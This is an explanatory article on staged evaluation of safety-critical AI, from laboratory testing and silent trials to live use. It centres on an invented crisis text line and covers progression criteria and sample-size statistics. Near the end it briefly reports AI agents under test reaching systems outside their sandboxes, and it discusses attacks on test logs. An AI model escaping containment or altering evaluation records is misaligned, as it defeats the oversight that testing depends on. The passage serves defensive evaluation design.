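# Staged evaluation of safety-critical AI before field trials with affected users

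## What staged evaluation is and why the order of tests matters

Staged evaluation means testing an AI system in steps. Developers first test the system where a failure would hurt nobody, and use it with people it could harm only after it has met conditions they wrote down beforehand. The approach comes from medicine, where new drugs have long gone through numbered trial phases, and most of the published evidence also comes from medicine. The case for staged evaluation is that systems that did well on their developers' data have repeatedly done badly, or made no difference, when used with patients and staff.

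One such system checked photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It had matched specialists in a large study of past images but failed in the field in Thailand. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* attributes the failure to the surroundings rather than the algorithm. Poor lighting and a weak internet connection made the system reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

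A model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by a blockage) in infants had an AUC of 0.90 in development. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients, the model's AUC was 0.50, according to *The silent trial*. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had also changed. Such a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Clinicians could not see the model's predictions, so its errors did not affect anyone's care.

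Other systems work but change little. In the British TRICORDER trial, half of the participating general practices received an AI stethoscope meant to detect heart disease early. The rate of heart failure detection in those practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, read as no good evidence of a benefit. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* explains that many doctors did not use the device consistently, and that detection was faster and more frequent when they did. The second part of this explanation is weaker than the first, because doctors chose when to use the stethoscope and may have used it more on patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

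Most losses are smaller. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding inside the skull, found that commercial products lost about 8% of their sensitivity (the share of real bleeds they detect) between controlled studies and clinical use. The loss was 14% for one type of bleed.

These are all examples of safety-critical AI, meaning AI systems whose errors can injure people or cause them other serious harm. Affected users are the people such a system serves or acts on, who would be harmed if it failed. They often don't operate it themselves. For example, a doctor uses the stethoscope, but the patient is harmed if it misses heart failure. A vulnerable participant is someone at higher risk of being wronged or harmed in a study because of illness, age, dependence, danger at home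 or limited capacity to consent. Vulnerability depends on the study as well as the person. A healthy adult who lives with a violent partner may be at grave risk from a research app that sends notifications to a shared phone, even if a blood test would pose no special risk.

### The usual order

A stage is a period of testing with a fixed level of realism and a fixed limit on who can be harmed. Before each stage begins, the team writes a progression criterion, a condition that must be met for testing to move to the next stage. Published pathways differ in detail, but most follow roughly this order.

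| Stage | What is real | What is simulated or held back | Who can be harmed | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | The software, and often records of past cases | Users, setting and consequences | Nobody directly, though past patients have a stake in the privacy of their records | Errors on damaged, rare or unfamiliar inputs; worse results for some subgroups |
| Rehearsal | People using the software: actors, volunteers or staff | The cases and the danger | Participants, mildly, through stress or fatigue | Misread screens, misplaced trust, steps that people skip |
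| Silent trial | Live cases, local equipment, data as it arrives | The system's influence, since nobody making decisions sees its output | Almost nobody, because care goes on as before | Distribution shift, missing data, delays |
| Supervised feasibility trial | Affected users and real decisions | Nothing, but staff watch and can step in | A small number of affected users | Whether people can use the system safely, and what they do with its output |
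| Comparative trial | Ordinary use, beside a group without the system | Nothing | A larger number of affected users | Whether people end up better off than under usual practice |
| Monitored use | Everything | Nothing | Everyone the system reaches | Rare harms, slow decline, effects of updates |

The failed systems help explain the order of the tests. A silent trial caught the kidney model's fault, which the old data could not have shown because the fault lay in how the new data differed. A silent trial in the Thai clinics, with their own lamps and internet connection, would probably have revealed the rejected images too. But a silent trial could not have shown that doctors would leave the stethoscope unused, because doctors don't see the system's advice during one. That problem appears only when real doctors have the device in a working clinic, and a feasibility trial in a few practices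 is a cheaper way to find it than a randomised trial.

Rehearsal and silent trial are the two stages whose order matters least. In a rehearsal, real users work through invented cases, while a silent trial runs the system on real cases without users. Neither can replace the other, but a team could reasonably run them side by side because neither lets the system influence what happens to an affected user. Medical pathways often have no separate rehearsal stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for instance, has six stages: development on past records, validation in other places and at later dates, silent evaluation, an early study of clinical impact and human factors, a randomised trial, and surveillance. Surgical robotics does include rehearsal. The white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* passes on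 a recommendation to examine a robot's AI components separately, then test on simulators, and only then operate on a first patient.

How much evidence each step requires depends on what the system can do to someone. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a paper on software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, proposes that evidence should grow stronger the closer the AI's output comes to an irreversible surgical act. When the software only labels anatomy on a screen, the surgeon still decides what to do. At the other extreme, an algorithm in a registered trial adjusts a patient's anaesthetic during an operation without an anaesthesiologist taking part in the decision.

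*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written largely by Google staff, presents its phases as a map for choosing methods "rather than a rigid sequence". But it also asks clinical and development teams to set passing thresholds at each phase gate, so it differs less from a ladder of stages than it sounds. Going back to an earlier stage is normal, but staging rules out moving forward without having passed. The kidney model's developers, for example, went back, corrected for the shifts they had found, and reached an AUC between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

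Most current work is at the early stages of evaluation. The anaesthetic trial comes from *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026), which used language models to sort 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov into five levels of maturity. Retrospective validation made up 38% of the studies and silent evaluation 21%, so well over half were not yet influencing anyone's care. These counts cannot show whether any one system went through the levels in order. Late-stage studies are even rarer for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* cites a count of 1,048 studies of such models on real-world clinical tasks, published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

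### From drug phases to AI phases

Drug development starts with laboratory and animal work. Researchers then look for a safe dose in phase 1, look for early signs of benefit and for side effects in phase 2, compare the drug with existing treatment in a large trial in phase 3, and monitor for problems after approval in phase 4. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) applied these phases to AI in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. Others had already divided AI evaluation into stages; *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists one such scheme from 2019 and another from 2020. Park and colleagues contributed a phase-by-phase comparison of AI with drugs and devices.

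Their phase 0 covers users' needs, data quality and the first measurements of accuracy. In phase 1, the developers tune the system for its intended setting and watch people use it in made-up scenarios. In phase 2, its intended users work with it in a medical setting under controlled conditions. Phase 3 is a full trial against standard care, and phase 4 is surveillance. Though all six are IBM employees, they add that developers should ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

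Five years later, Jacqueline You and colleagues published a four-phase version in *npj Digital Medicine* for hospitals deploying AI, including tools that do not count as medical devices. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the four phases. Phase 1 (safety) tests the model on past records or in silent mode. Phase 2 (efficacy) runs it on live data, mostly in the background, while the team decides who will act on the output and checks fairness across patient groups. Phase 3 (effectiveness) extends it to several clinical settings and compares it with current care, and phase 4 monitors it.

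The two schemes use the same phase numbers for largely different stages. Clinicians work with the system in Park's phase 2, but most of them still cannot see it in You's phase 2. A hospital whose supplier reports good "phase 2 results" therefore has to ask which scheme the supplier followed. You's scheme, at least in this description, also goes from running in the background to use in several clinical settings, with no separate phase for a small, closely watched first use.

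DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies of that small first use. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) drew it up with 151 experts from 18 countries and present it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They argue that a small live study should come before any large trial because it checks safety at limited scale, shows how people work with the system and exposes obstacles that would disrupt the larger one.

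### Where the drug analogy fails

In a first human drug trial, researchers start with a low dose and stop at the first sign of harm. Software has no dose, but a system's authority over treatment is a closer equivalent than its threshold for flagging disease, which Park and colleagues propose as a substitute. Rokach grades systems by authority, starting with those that run silently, then those that advise, those built into the workflow, and finally those that change treatment without a human reviewing each decision. Moving up that scale slowly, with few people exposed at each step, limits harm in roughly the way a rising dose does. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms, but adjusting it does not give researchers the same way to start small and stop early.

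A drug also stays the same molecule throughout a trial, but AI systems get new versions, sometimes from an outside supplier on the supplier's schedule. This is a real difficulty for staging, because a test result applies only to the version tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) reports an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that a single trial of a frozen model is becoming unrealistic, and that trials should allow updates under continuous monitoring. Park and colleagues conceded in 2020 that a system that keeps learning may need several phases repeated at once.

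The third difference probably matters most. A drug acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it, but most medical AI affects patients only through what someone does after reading its output. Users may ignore a good system because they distrust it, or repeat its mistakes because they trust it too much. Park and colleagues conclude that the right comparison is clinicians with the tool against clinicians without it, not the tool against clinicians.

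Surgery is in some ways the better parallel because a new operation, like an AI system, changes while people learn to use it, and its results depend on who performs it. The IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI* borrows from IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new operations in stages. It points out that a comparison is biased against the new method until the teams using it have stopped improving. A large trial that starts too early can therefore lead to the rejection of a system that would have worked.

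### What existing frameworks cover

Much guidance is available for planning a sequence of tests. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks published between 2016 and 2025 and found them strongest on describing datasets, documenting model development, and transparent reporting, but weak on the move into use. Of the 44 frameworks that dealt with more than ethics, 39 were meant for research and only 4 for judging usefulness in the clinic. Fourteen named any measure of technical performance, and seven named a clinical measure, such as the chance that a patient with a positive result really has the disease. Human oversight was the least covered of the ten ethical principles that the reviewers took from UNESCO. No framework met the review's full standard for validation and performance.

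That last result is less serious than it sounds, because the reviewers included a broad range of documents. According to their own table, one of these, a review of dental schools' policies on generative AI, neither creates nor validates an evaluation framework. Reporting guidelines such as DECIDE-AI also score poorly on performance measures, as expected of documents about what to report. The frameworks of Park and of You are not among the 46, perhaps because the reviewers excluded conceptual papers without empirical testing. Still, planners face a real gap, because the checklists explain how to write up a stage far better than they explain what must be true before the next one starts. Only two of the 46 had been empirically validated, so the belief that following a framework makes patients safer rests mostly on reasoning.

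### The ethical argument for the order

The reasoning has four premises.

1. Putting people at risk in order to learn something needs a justification, and the knowledge gained has to supply much of it.
2. If a safer test would yield the same knowledge, the riskier test loses that justification.
3. Safer tests can find many of the faults that would otherwise hurt affected users.
4. Where risk to people remains, those with the most to lose should not be the first to discover avoidable faults.

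The first three imply that laboratory work, rehearsal and silent running come before live use. The fourth implies that, once live use begins, vulnerable participants should generally encounter the system after people better able to withstand a failure.

The second premise justifies delaying a live trial, but it also makes one necessary eventually, because no silent trial can show how a frightened patient or an overworked nurse will respond to the system's advice. A developer who went straight from silent trials to general release would still be running a live experiment, but on everyone and without monitoring the results.

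The third premise is a factual claim that could be false for a particular system. The kidney model supports it, and so does the view of Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on guidance for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), she describes these trials as a low-risk way to test technology and says she would like them to become mandatory. But an early test that predicts nothing about later performance protects nobody and delays a system that might have helped people. The premise therefore depends on choosing early tests that resemble the eventual use.

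The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that protecting vulnerable people leads to excluding them. If researchers keep frail, frightened or dependent people out of every trial, the system is released without having been tested on them, and they discover its faults anyway. But the premise only concerns who goes first and which faults were avoidable, so it is compatible with a duty to include vulnerable people before release. Sometimes there is no less vulnerable group to test first. A model that reads infants' kidney scans has to be tried on infants, and most of the protection then comes from the silent trial, which tests the model on the right patients before anyone acts on its predictions.

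## Planning the stages and setting the criteria for moving on

Staged testing protects people only from faults that an early stage can find. Planning therefore starts with a list of hazards, or ways the system could harm someone. For each hazard, the team works out which stage could reveal it and what result would be good enough to move on to the next stage.

Suppose a charity runs a text line for people in distress, in five languages. Volunteers answer the messages, but people wait at busy hours. The charity wants an AI assistant that replies at once and alerts a human counsellor whenever someone discloses a crisis, such as a plan to end their life or a violent partner in the house. About 2% of conversations involve a crisis. The charity and all its figures are invented.

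### Matching hazards to stages

The team grades each hazard by severity and likelihood. Likelihood combines how often the dangerous situation comes up with how often the system fails when it does. If 2% of conversations involve a crisis and the assistant misses 1% of crises, it fails in one conversation out of 5,000. On a line with 100,000 conversations a year, it would fail 20 people a year.

It is better to grade severity and likelihood separately, because severity determines how strict the limit should be and likelihood determines how much testing is needed to see the failure. Multiplying the two scores is a common shortcut, but it can rank the most important hazard here too low. A rate of one in 5,000 gets a low likelihood score, so missed crises might rank below clumsy phrasing that annoys one user in ten.

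The team then assigns each hazard to the first stage that includes its cause, because earlier stages cannot expose it. For example, the hazard of a counsellor overlooking an alert belongs to the first stage that includes counsellors.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood before testing | Earliest stage that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses a crisis | Death or serious injury | Crises are uncommon; miss rate unknown | Laboratory, because written conversations are enough to trigger it |
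| The assistant gives dangerous advice, such as confronting a violent partner | Death or serious injury | Probably rare | Laboratory |
| A counsellor overlooks or dismisses an alert | Death or serious injury | High if many alerts are false | Rehearsal, with staff at the real screens |
| Alerts arrive late when the line is busy | Serious | High at peak hours | Silent trial, on live traffic and the charity's own computers |
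| Real users write in ways the test writers did not imagine | Serious | High | Silent trial |
| People hide a crisis, or leave, because a machine is replying | Serious | Unknown | Supervised feasibility trial, with users who know what they are writing to |

Robotics teams can draw up the same kind of list. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chart which kinds of fault each stage can expose in a robot. They judge that simulation covers physical contact only partly, that controlled tests on the real machine cover it properly, and that nothing before a small pilot deployment covers exposure to the field.

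A hazard stays on the list after the first stage that tests for it. The charity would look for missed crises again in the silent trial and the first live trial, but it has to decide which stage will provide the main evidence. That depends on which stages can expose the fault and supply enough cases.

### What a criterion has to contain

*Risk Management Core* (2023), a framework for automated driving, ties each identified risk to one or more acceptance criteria. The developers compare the risk that remains with the acceptable level, and if it is too high they go back and reduce it. To be usable in this way, a progression criterion needs six parts. For missed crises, the charity might write:

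- Measure: the share of crisis conversations in which the assistant fails to alert a counsellor by its next reply.
- Threshold: below 1%, at 95% confidence.
- Sample: 299 crisis conversations that the developers have never seen, with no misses.
- Subgroups: the same test, separately, in each of the five languages.
- Decision: a panel that does not work for the developer.
- After a failure: the developers find the cause, fix it and face a new set of conversations. Until a language passes, only volunteers answer in it.

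People in danger often hint at it instead of saying so directly. If a team decides which hints count as disclosures only after seeing the results, it can explain away most of the disclosures the assistant missed. Two counsellors should therefore label every conversation before the team tests the assistant on it.

The threshold for moving on needs a reason. In *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to justify every numerical target, whether by earlier studies, clinical assumptions or agreement among the people concerned. Driving regulators start from human performance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds this baseline in both UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426. The EU regulation also ties its criteria to the conditions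 in which the particular vehicle is meant to operate, which the UN regulation does not.

The charity's equivalent baseline is the rate at which its volunteers miss crises, which experienced counsellors could estimate by rereading past conversations. A 1% limit would require the assistant to do better than volunteers who miss 3%, but if volunteers miss only 0.2%, an assistant could pass at just under 1% and still miss almost five times as many crises as they do. The rest of the example assumes that 1% is a sensible limit.

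### How many clean results are enough

Suppose the assistant misses a fraction p of crises, and the test conversations are independent of one another. The chance that it handles all n of them correctly is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. An assistant with a 1% miss rate would therefore get through 100 test conversations without a miss about 37% of the time.

To find out what a clean test rules out, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

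(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value above which such a result would occur less than 5% of the time. For 100 conversations the bound is 2.95%, so a test with no misses can't rule out a miss rate of almost 3% at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that an assistant with a miss rate above the bound would fail the test more than 95% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% probability of being safe.

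Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in medical journals back to 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and advises readers of a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the charity, because a grader who cannot recognise a miss will always count zero misses.

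You can adapt the exact formula to other confidence levels by changing the 0.05, which is why *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends it over the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the charity would need 459 clean conversations to rule out a 1% miss rate.

At 95% confidence, the team needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07 cases, rounded up to 299. If the team wants to allow one miss, it needs at least 473 cases to keep the combined chance of zero or one miss under 5%. The larger test is worth considering because a test that allows no misses often fails good systems. The table shows the results expected for an assistant whose true miss rate is 0.1% in every language, a tenth of the limit.

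| Misses allowed | Conversations per language | Conversations for five languages | Chance a 0.1% assistant passes in one language | Chance it passes in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,495 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,365 | 92% | 65% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 97% | 88% |

All three tests are equally strict on an assistant with a 1% fault rate. The extra conversations in the longer tests protect the developer, and indirectly the users, by reducing the chance of rejecting an assistant that would have helped. A charity that uses the test with the fewest conversations should expect to reject a very good assistant about four times in five.

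Splitting one set of 299 conversations across the five languages would save most of this work but leave only about 60 per language. Finding no misses in 60 conversations would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 4.9%.

### Why the laboratory has to carry this hazard

If only 2% of real conversations involve a crisis, the charity would need about 15,000 conversations to see 299 crises. A first live trial with 100 conversations would contain two crises on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none. For a language that accounts for 5% of the traffic, the charity would have to wait for 299,000 conversations to see 299 crises in that language.

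A busy line could reach 15,000 conversations in a silent trial without endangering anybody, but counsellors would have to read all of them, because any missed crises would be among the conversations the assistant did not flag. Collecting the 299 crises live would be worse, since an assistant with a 1% miss rate would be expected to miss about three people in crisis.

Laboratory tests can consist entirely of crises, in whatever languages the team chooses, so they have to supply the main evidence. The silent trial can then check whether real crises resemble those in the tests, which takes far fewer cases. If they don't, the laboratory result is weak evidence about real crises, however many conversations it is based on.

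### When test conversations are too alike

The calculation assumes 1,495 independent conversations, which somebody has to write. The obvious way to reduce that work is to write a few dozen and have a language model reword each one many times.

Suppose the team writes 30 situations and rewords each ten ways, for 300 conversations in one language. If the assistant treats all ten versions of a situation alike, the test gives only as much information as 30 independent conversations. Zero misses then rules out miss rates above 9.5%, whereas 300 independent conversations would rule out rates above 1%. In practice the versions will agree only partly. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With ten versions and ρ at 0.5, the 300 conversations give as much information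 as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5.3%.

Rewording is still useful for checking whether a misspelling or a change of tone causes the assistant to make mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend grouping generated test cases by the mechanism that causes the failure, so that nobody mistakes repeated variants for broad coverage. For the charity, one group might contain crises that come out only in the tenth message, and another might contain crises that the person disguises as a question about a friend.

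Duplication also has less obvious forms. If one person writes all 299 conversations, they all reflect that person's idea of how desperate people talk. Running the same conversation 50 times measures how much the assistant's replies to it vary, not how the assistant handles other conversations. If the team translates one set of 299 into five languages, the calculation still holds for each language, but the team cannot pool the results as 1,495 independent trials. The translated English may also be unlike anything that speakers of those languages would write.

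A test set also has to be one that the developers have not used to improve the assistant. Once they have fixed a miss, the conversation that revealed it shows only that the fix worked. The budget should allow for a second attempt, which needs new conversations.

### Events too rare to test for directly

The standard example is the driverless car. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation as the charity, but treated each mile, rather than each conversation, as a trial. Their formula was C = 1 − R^n, where C is the level of confidence, R is the chance of driving a mile without a death, and n is the number of miles driven.

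To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Since real cars will have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time of their study, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own.

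"Driving to Safety" concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that developers would need other methods. Its figures also suggest that developers could measure injuries instead of deaths. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a vehicle matched that rate.

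Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the distance in the test that RAND described. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Those miles are not equivalent to RAND's test, because the cars drove them in public service, after release, and on many successive versions of the software. They do support the point about rare events. In March 2026, with 220.6 million miles recorded, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but it did not report fatal crashes separately because the mileage was still too small for a statistically significant result.

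*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes part of how Waymo made its release decision. Waymo ran each candidate version of the software through a set of simulated near-collisions, scored it on collisions and serious injuries, and compared the totals with acceptance criteria before deciding whether the cars could drive without anyone at the wheel. It also reviewed how a new driving area differed from earlier ones and which scenarios were new.

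The charity's plan uses the same two methods. It counts missed crises instead of waiting to count deaths, and it simulates dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. The plan also needs criteria other than the number of missed crises, because a missed crisis does not always end in harm, and an assistant that catches every crisis may still handle the person badly.

### Pass marks, bands and averages

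The missed-crisis criterion has a single pass mark. Medical researchers often prefer three bands when they judge a pilot trial, the small early phase that shows whether a large trial is practicable. In *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017) drew on a literature review and a workshop with trial researchers, statisticians and funders to recommend a traffic-light system: green means go on, amber means amend the design and then go on, and red means stop. They reasoned that many shortfalls can be fixed. For example, a trial need not be abandoned because it recruits badly for a few months while its manager is ill.

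*Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* sets out bands for deciding whether STARFISH, a trial of steroid treatment for sudden hearing loss, should continue. The trial continues unchanged only if recruitment reaches its target, at least 90% of patients keep to their treatment and fewer than 5% drop out. If any of the three results is red, the team must discuss with the steering committee and the funder whether the trial can go on, but it does not stop automatically.

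A trial of a programme for people caring for hip fracture patients had five criteria for moving on. *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* reports that one came out green, one amber and two red. For example, only 11% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and anything under 20% was red. The fifth had no result because too few carers had returned their logs. A plan should state in advance how missing data will be treated, and if the data needed to check for a dangerous failure are missing, the system should be treated as not having passed.

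The stop, amend and go bands need checking for overlap at their edges. In *Recruitment for a digitally based follow-up program*, a pilot trial for people with chronic lung disease, a median of four participants per practice counts as both stop and amend, and agreement from exactly half of the invited practices counts as both amend and go.

Avery and colleagues describe what teams did after missing their targets. The COMMANDO trial, which gave obese children a scale that tracked how they ate, met none of its criteria and stopped. A trial of exercise support in Sheffield missed several, went ahead with changes, and later closed early because it could not recruit and keep enough people. By-Band-Sleeve, which compared operations for obesity, had expected 30% of eligible patients to agree to take part at first. Fewer did, so the team lowered the figure to 20% for the first 18 months, and the main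 trial went ahead. Three cases are too few to show whether bands lead to better decisions than pass marks, and the wider literature doesn't help much. The review behind the recommendations covered 309 publications but found only 11 trials of this type, and their reports often left out how the researchers had set or used the criteria.

Most of these criteria concern recruitment and paperwork, where a shortfall loses time and money, so an amber rating, "amend and go on", is reasonable. It is not suitable for missed crises if it lets the assistant start talking to people in danger while the developers work on the problem. A hazard that can kill should have a fixed limit, and the assistant should take the same test again after any amendment.

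An assistant that flagged every conversation would never miss a crisis, so the charity needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed crises. If the assistant wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary conversations, 15,000 conversations would bring about 1,470 false alarms alongside 300 real crises. Counsellors might well stop taking alerts seriously, and a counsellor dismissing an alert is already on the hazard list. False alarms are a nuisance that the developers can reduce gradually, so the charity can still use bands for them. It might go on below 5%, amend between 5% and 15%, and stop above 15%.

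Evaluators should be more suspicious of averages than of either kind of limit. An assistant that never flagged anything would be right in 98% of the charity's conversations but would miss every crisis. An average over languages can hide almost as much. If one of the five languages accounts for 5% of crises, and the assistant misses a fifth of the crises in that language but none in the other four, the overall miss rate is only 1%.

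In robotics, Yang and colleagues separate tasks that the robot completes safely from those it completes by doing something dangerous, whereas a plain success rate counts both as equally good. They also hold that a system's overall grade cannot be higher than its weakest safety-critical part allows. Mellor and colleagues mention that a pilot trial could be judged by its worst criterion or by weighing all the criteria together. Weighing them together is sensible when a trial keeps its patients despite recruiting slowly, but not when it would let fast replies offset missed crises.

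For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, put hard limits first in the same way. Developers cap catastrophic events and rule violations, require a minimum of auditable records, and only then improve usefulness within those bounds. Their table of release gates has three tiers:

1. On replays of past incidents, the agent shows no relapse in the highest-priority scenarios and breaks no rule in the policy tests.
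2. In simulations and attacks by testers, catastrophic events stay below a limit such as 0.1%, and the agent leaks nothing highly sensitive.
3. In shadow mode or with a small share of live traffic, anomalies stay rare, and any violation automatically brings back the previous version.

These gates are more definite than most published criteria for AI, but they are incomplete as progression criteria. The table omits the sample size and who decides whether a system moves on. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets the 0.1% limit would take 2,995 independent episodes without a catastrophe. The third tier also applies a single gate to shadow mode, in which the agent can hurt almost nobody, and live use, in which it can cause harm. The accompanying text treats these as separate steps and recommends confidence intervals and adequate statistical power, so a team that read only the table would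 miss some of the best advice.

### Who decides, and whether a limit may change

By the time results arrive, the developer has spent the money and probably announced a launch date. Park and colleagues advise that developers should not evaluate their own tools, and this advice applies even more strongly to deciding what the results mean.

Medical trials offer a model. In the British trials that Avery and colleagues describe, the researchers and the funder agree on the criteria before the trial begins, and an independent steering committee helps to judge the results. This work is separate from applying the stopping rules that protect participants during a trial. *Cancer patients' needs assessment in primary care* sets out the protocol for CANAssess, a trial about assessing the needs of cancer patients. The committee and the funder approve the bands in advance, and the committee then sees the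 data broken down by trial arm and by general practice. In the lung disease pilot, by contrast, the project group itself discusses an amber result. Leaving the discussion to the project group is tolerable for recruitment figures but would be much too weak a safeguard for missed crises.

The charity's panel might include a senior counsellor, a statistician and someone who has used the line in a crisis, none of them paid by the developer. The developer would present the results and answer questions but have no vote. Outsiders understand the system less well and slow the process down, but a precise criterion makes up for much of this, because the panel mainly has to check whether the results meet a condition that everyone accepted months earlier. An independent panel is also of little use if the developer chose the test conversations. Yang and colleagues consider independent evaluation most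 important where developers select the scenarios or interpret ambiguous results. The charity should therefore commission the conversations itself and keep them from the developer until the test.

The pressure to relax a limit is greatest just after a narrow failure. Suppose the criterion requires confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of crises, and it misses two out of 299. It fails, because two misses in 299 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.1%. Somebody will still point out that the observed rate, 0.67%, is below 1%.

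The team has to choose its test before the first conversation. Suppose an assistant fails once in the 299-conversation test, which allows no failures. If the team could then run another 174 conversations and apply the 473-conversation test, which allows one failure, a faulty assistant would be more likely to pass. An assistant with a 1% fault has just under a 5% chance of passing each test on its own, but a 7.6% chance if it may pass the short test or, failing that, the long one. Repeated attempts increase the chance further. If the 1% fault remains unfixed, the assistant has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five fresh tests, and a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14. The plan should limit the number of attempts, or require the developers to show the panel what caused each failure before they try again.

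Mellor and colleagues allow more flexibility, but their criteria concern whether a larger trial can be carried out. They want researchers to set these criteria before a pilot begins, since criteria chosen afterwards would be biased. They also call them "guidelines rather than strict rules" and allow a team to redefine a criterion if the trial's design changes. Small pilots measure feasibility so imprecisely that a rigid cut-off would often be missed by chance. By-Band-Sleeve's lower recruitment figure was a change to a feasibility criterion, and it slowed the trial without putting patients in more danger.

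A safety limit can also turn out to be wrong. The charity might learn from a new review of old conversations that its volunteers miss far fewer crises than it had thought, and tighten the limit. It might conceivably find a good reason to loosen the limit, but that reason has to come from outside the test results, and the panel, not the developer, has to accept it. The assistant should then be tested against the new limit on fresh conversations. Mellor and colleagues ask researchers to report every changed criterion with the reason for the change. For a safety limit, the report should also give the old figure and the assistant's result against it.

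## Laboratory robustness testing

Once the panel has accepted the criteria, laboratory testing can begin on past or invented cases. Most developers already measure accuracy at this point. Robustness is how well that performance holds when the inputs, users or settings differ from those the developers had in mind. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that tests medical language models for qualities including fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation. The 16 commonly used models in the study did consistently better on ordinary questions of medical knowledge than on MedGuard. A high score on medical knowledge therefore does not remove the need for robustness tests.

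### Freezing the version and containing the test

The team first freezes the version it will test. For a product built on a language model, this version includes the developer's hidden instructions to the model, the documents the model can search, the settings that control randomness, and any filter that checks replies before users see them.

The wording of instructions and the way a test is run can change the results. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the medical advice of general-purpose language models and specialised clinical tools. Instructions asking for complete advice improved the general-purpose models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools. The researchers also tested some products by hand, as a doctor would use them, and these scores were lower than the automated ones wherever they had both. The manual and automated tests took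 place at slightly different times, so product updates may explain part of the difference.

If an outside supplier provides the model, the charity should ask for a dated version that the supplier agrees not to change. It should also run the same 50 conversations at the start and end of testing, repeating each one several times because a language model can answer the same message differently on different runs. A larger difference between the start and end than between repeats suggests that something has changed.

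In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their test environments, so a laboratory stage is harmless only if the team has contained it. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) write in *AI Sandboxes* that a proper test environment needs a boundary, monitors, a way to intervene and a preserved record. The charity's test copy should have no means of texting real phones or paging counsellors on duty, no passwords to live records, and no internet access beyond what the test needs. The team should remove these connections, because telling the assistant not to use them is not enough. Singh and colleagues also consider attacks on the test equipment and its evidence. Such attacks are a good reason to keep logs and scores where the system can't alter them.

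### New data and damaged data

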